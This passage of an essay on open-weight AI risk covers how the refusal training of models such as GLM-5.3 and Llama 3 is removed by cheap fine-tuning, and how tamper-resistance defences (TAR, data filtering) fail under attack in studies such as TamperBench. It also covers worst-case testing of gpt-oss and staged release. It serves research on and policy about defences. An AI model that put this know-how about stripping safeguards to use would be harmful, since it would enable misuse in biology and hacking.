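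Removing the safeguards from this larger model therefore took much longer than minutes. Six hundred GPU-hours is 25 days of work for a single GPU, about 800 times what Volkov used, for a model less than five times as large. The difference between Anthropic's two figures suggests much of the time went on trial and error, which Volkov's 45 minutes presumably left out. Even so, $1,200 is a trivial sum for a criminal group and very small compared with the cost of training the model.

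Tse and colleagues argue that money and skill still limit who can alter the largest models, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But this limit is weaker than it sounds because, as they also point out, one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download. People put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days, adding to thousands of other altered models. Whoever removes the safeguards first pays for the removal, and later users pay only to run the model.

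GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which is still an obstacle to running it. But anyone can rent that hardware, and a smaller version of the model is cheaper to run. In one of Anthropic's sessions, the smaller version turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

### Evidence of real attacks

Simulated attacks show what a model could do for a criminal, but not whether criminals have used it that way. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made this point on 6 October 2026. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

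It does weaken the case for expecting immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and attacks with an open model are unusually hard to attribute. When someone misuses a closed model, the company has records and may be able to identify the account, whereas Z.ai can't see what people do with GLM-5.3 on a rented machine. Serious attacks could have happened without anyone but the attackers knowing which model they used.

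Even a confirmed attack with an open model would not settle whether weights should be released. Palisade showed that safeguards can be removed, but the attacker might have left them in place and tricked the model with a cover story. And if no open models existed, some attackers would presumably use closed ones, by tricking them or by using someone else's access.

### Withholding, delaying and defending

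Companies' choices in 2026 were more varied than the two options in the 2023 argument, allowing distribution or refusing it. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no end date. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then published everything. A delay doesn't keep the model from attackers in the long run, but it can let defenders find and fix flaws first. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview during its restricted release, and two weeks is very little time to repair that many.

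A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors can't succeed, because if one company withholds its weights, another will publish something similar a few months later. In the writer's view, governments should expect everyone to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5.0 on their desk, and should focus on securing public and private computer systems. This position is consistent with what Palisade demonstrated but conflicts with the policy that Lermen and colleagues drew from it.

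That is a strong reply for hacking, because the same model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's maker, who can then fix it. It is much weaker for biological weapons. A browser maker can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new disease that quickly.

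## Can an open-weight model keep its safeguards under fine-tuning?

Safeguards that outlast a model's release would help a great deal where society can't fix the damage quickly, as with a new disease. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only try to make removal harder. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards by changing its weights.

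Volkov put the time needed to remove Llama 3 8B's safety training at five minutes and the cost at less than 50 cents. A useful safeguard has to raise that cost well towards the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, since an attacker who could afford that would have no need to strip someone else's model. Researchers usually measure progress by how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. This count is a poor measure of the skill an attacker needs, but skill may matter less and less. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that an attacker with an AI model that can do the engineering mainly has to worry about cost.

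### Training against a simulated attacker

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to make safeguards harder to remove by training the model against simulated attacks. They applied this method, called TAR, to Llama 3 8B, the smaller of Volkov's two models.

They begin by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to be durable. Then they repeat a loop, 750 times in the main experiments. In each round they fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and check how much of the safeguard the copy has lost. They go back to the original and adjust its weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. At the same time, they correct for any damage to the model's ordinary abilities. In symbols, they look for weights θ that minimise

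λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

The average is over the simulated attacks. The researchers measure L_safety on the model after each attack, and it is small when the safeguard has survived. L_ability is small when the model before the attack still predicts harmless text well and its internal activity on that text has changed little. The two λs set how much ability the developer is willing to give up for resistance.

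Minimising the first part is difficult because it requires working out how a change to the original weights would carry through 64 steps of an attacker's training. Tamirisa and colleagues simplify this by treating the attack as a fixed change added to the weights. They find the adjustment that would have helped the attacked copy and apply it to the original.

The choice of L_safety also mattered. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers had more success training the model so that an attacked copy's next-word predictions would be as uncertain as possible. This eventually hindered the attacker throughout fine-tuning. When they instead trained the model to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, it learned to disrupt the first few steps, and then the attacker recovered.

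The tests used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Subject | Score with no defence | Score with TAR, after attack | General knowledge with no defence | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
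| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the same attacks, the biosecurity score rose back to 61.3% with the best competing defence. This looked like a breakthrough at the time, though general knowledge scores fell by more than 10 points on average.

TAR did much less to protect refusal, which is what Badllama 3 removed. After five kinds of fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. (The paper's text gives 61.7% for TAR.) TAR also made the model worse at conversation, and it held up unevenly against low-rank fine-tuning, the cheap method that Volkov used as standard.

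### What happened when others attacked the defences

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used case studies to examine several defences meant to survive changes to a model's weights, and warned against relying too much on such methods in their current state. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that one of these defences, TAR, struggled to resist fine-tuning in Qi and colleagues' study and in another, and that the defended models lost fluency and unrelated abilities.

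This pattern is general. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred fine-tuning steps. I suspect much of the discrepancy comes from who chooses the attacks.

 An inventor tests a fixed list, while a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

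In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built that persistence into their test. They put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, two of which were harmless fine-tuning of the sort a business might do. They tried each attack on each model 40 times with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They excluded any attempt that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by more than 10%, because a badly damaged model can look dangerous but be useless to a criminal. A separate model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

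All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the ability test, against 45% for the ordinary one. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's abilities intact but lowered the worst score by only 0.01.

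Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full-strength attacks without a serious loss of ability. Some did better against a much weaker attack, in which only a small share of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. After tuning, one defence cut the score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 under this attack. These methods may therefore still protect against accidents and half-hearted attempts. Most of the tests used models of up to 8 billion weights, but a smaller trial on Llama 3 70B, which reached a score of 0.93, gave no sign that larger models are harder to attack.

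Three other papers from 2026 also describe defences that fail. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* describes failures against simple methods, *A Few Steps Further* describes failures under longer training, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes failures against tampering that leaves the weights unchanged.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

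All of these defences are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, instead filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learned it.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The filter first searched documents for keywords taken from biology papers related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these keywords to need further review. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped the rest, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents during the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did as well as one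 trained on unfiltered data on tests unrelated to biology.

The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, which the researchers estimate is more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly weakened one of those defences but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

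The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training data. The harmless stand-in data and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data should be harder to assemble, though it is still unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

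The evidence for filtering is also limited. The models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and Casper led both this study and the 2026 survey that counts it as a success. TamperBench did not include filtered models, so filtering has not been tested against the same persistent attackers.

### Why filtering would not have stopped Badllama 3

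Filtering pretraining data seems to help keep specialist knowledge out of a model after fine-tuning, but not to protect refusal. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, the models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can catch most of them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text.

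Dombrowski and colleagues calculate dangerous capability as accuracy multiplied by compliance. Refusal training lowers compliance, and Volkov raised it again in minutes. Filtering lowers accuracy instead, so even if someone made a filtered Llama agree to help with a biological weapon, its answers would be much less accurate.

A model whose training data was filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract first. A second defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the dangerous subject, stopped the models from using the abstracts, but it failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the models. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker could find easily available information without the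 model. That is fair for a single fact but less reassuring for a long project, because experts are better than novices at finding and using what they need, and Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether the same is true of large models.

Hacking knowledge is harder still to filter out, because what helps someone break into a network also helps someone defend it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. This is a problem because hacking is also where the evidence of dangerous ability in models such as GLM-5.3 is clearest.

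Partial filtering may achieve nothing, even in biology. Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. The most likely explanation is that facts in the removed data often also appeared in the data that was kept.

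### Judging a model as if its safeguards were gone

If no safeguard can be trusted to last, a developer can at least test what the model would do without one, but few seem to have done so. Dombrowski and colleagues found little public evidence in 2025 that developers of open models tested thoroughly for this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose makers had reported fine-tuning attacks on it before release.

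Wallace and colleagues played the role of a skilled attacker who has millions of dollars' worth of computing power and can gather specialist data, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods. First they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without hurting its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

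The results show that a refusal test reveals little about what a model can do after fine-tuning. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. It still scored lower than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a task closer to the practical work that would hold a novice back.

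OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, but did worse on the others and at hacking. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already openly available, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

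OpenAI was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. But its choice not to fine-tune rival open models in the same way worked against it, because the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. A more lasting problem is that a test can only use the methods available at the time.

Such tests matter more as models grow, because the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured is wider in larger models. Their figures may be too low. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary from FAR.AI, warns that the toolkit covers only two ways of removing safeguards and that its small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the gap before training begins, while they can still change the model's size.

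### Staged release and stricter thresholds

A developer with a worrying result could release the model in stages. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue against treating release as a yes-or-no decision and would widen access only as evidence accumulates that the risks are under control. A developer might start with a few testers, then offer the model as a monitored service, and publish the weights last. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of the model on the developer's servers, but this slows the model down, and users might still reconstruct the missing part. Running an encrypted model is practical only up to tens of millions of weights, far fewer than even the smaller Llama 3 has.

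Each stage gives the developer a chance to notice a problem and stop the release. The developer loses that chance once the weights are public, so the usefulness of the stages depends on the rule for deciding when to move to the next one.

Tse and colleagues propose such a rule in the framework they wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026. They weigh three things against how much harm society could absorb: what a skilled team could make the model do, who could obtain it, and where people might use it. If the risk would be broadly acceptable even with the safeguards removed, the developer can publish the weights. If the risk would be tolerable only with further precautions, the developer should restrict or stage the release. If the model crosses a red line, for instance in biological threats or hacking, the developer should suspend the release.

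On this approach, the answer for a given model can change as society's defences improve. But Tse and colleagues describe their stricter threshold for open models as a "holistic judgment" and give no figure for how much lower it should be than the threshold for closed ones. Two developers acting in good faith could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results. A developer that later realises its published model belonged in the red zone will have to rely on others, such as the platforms that host copies, to limit the damage.
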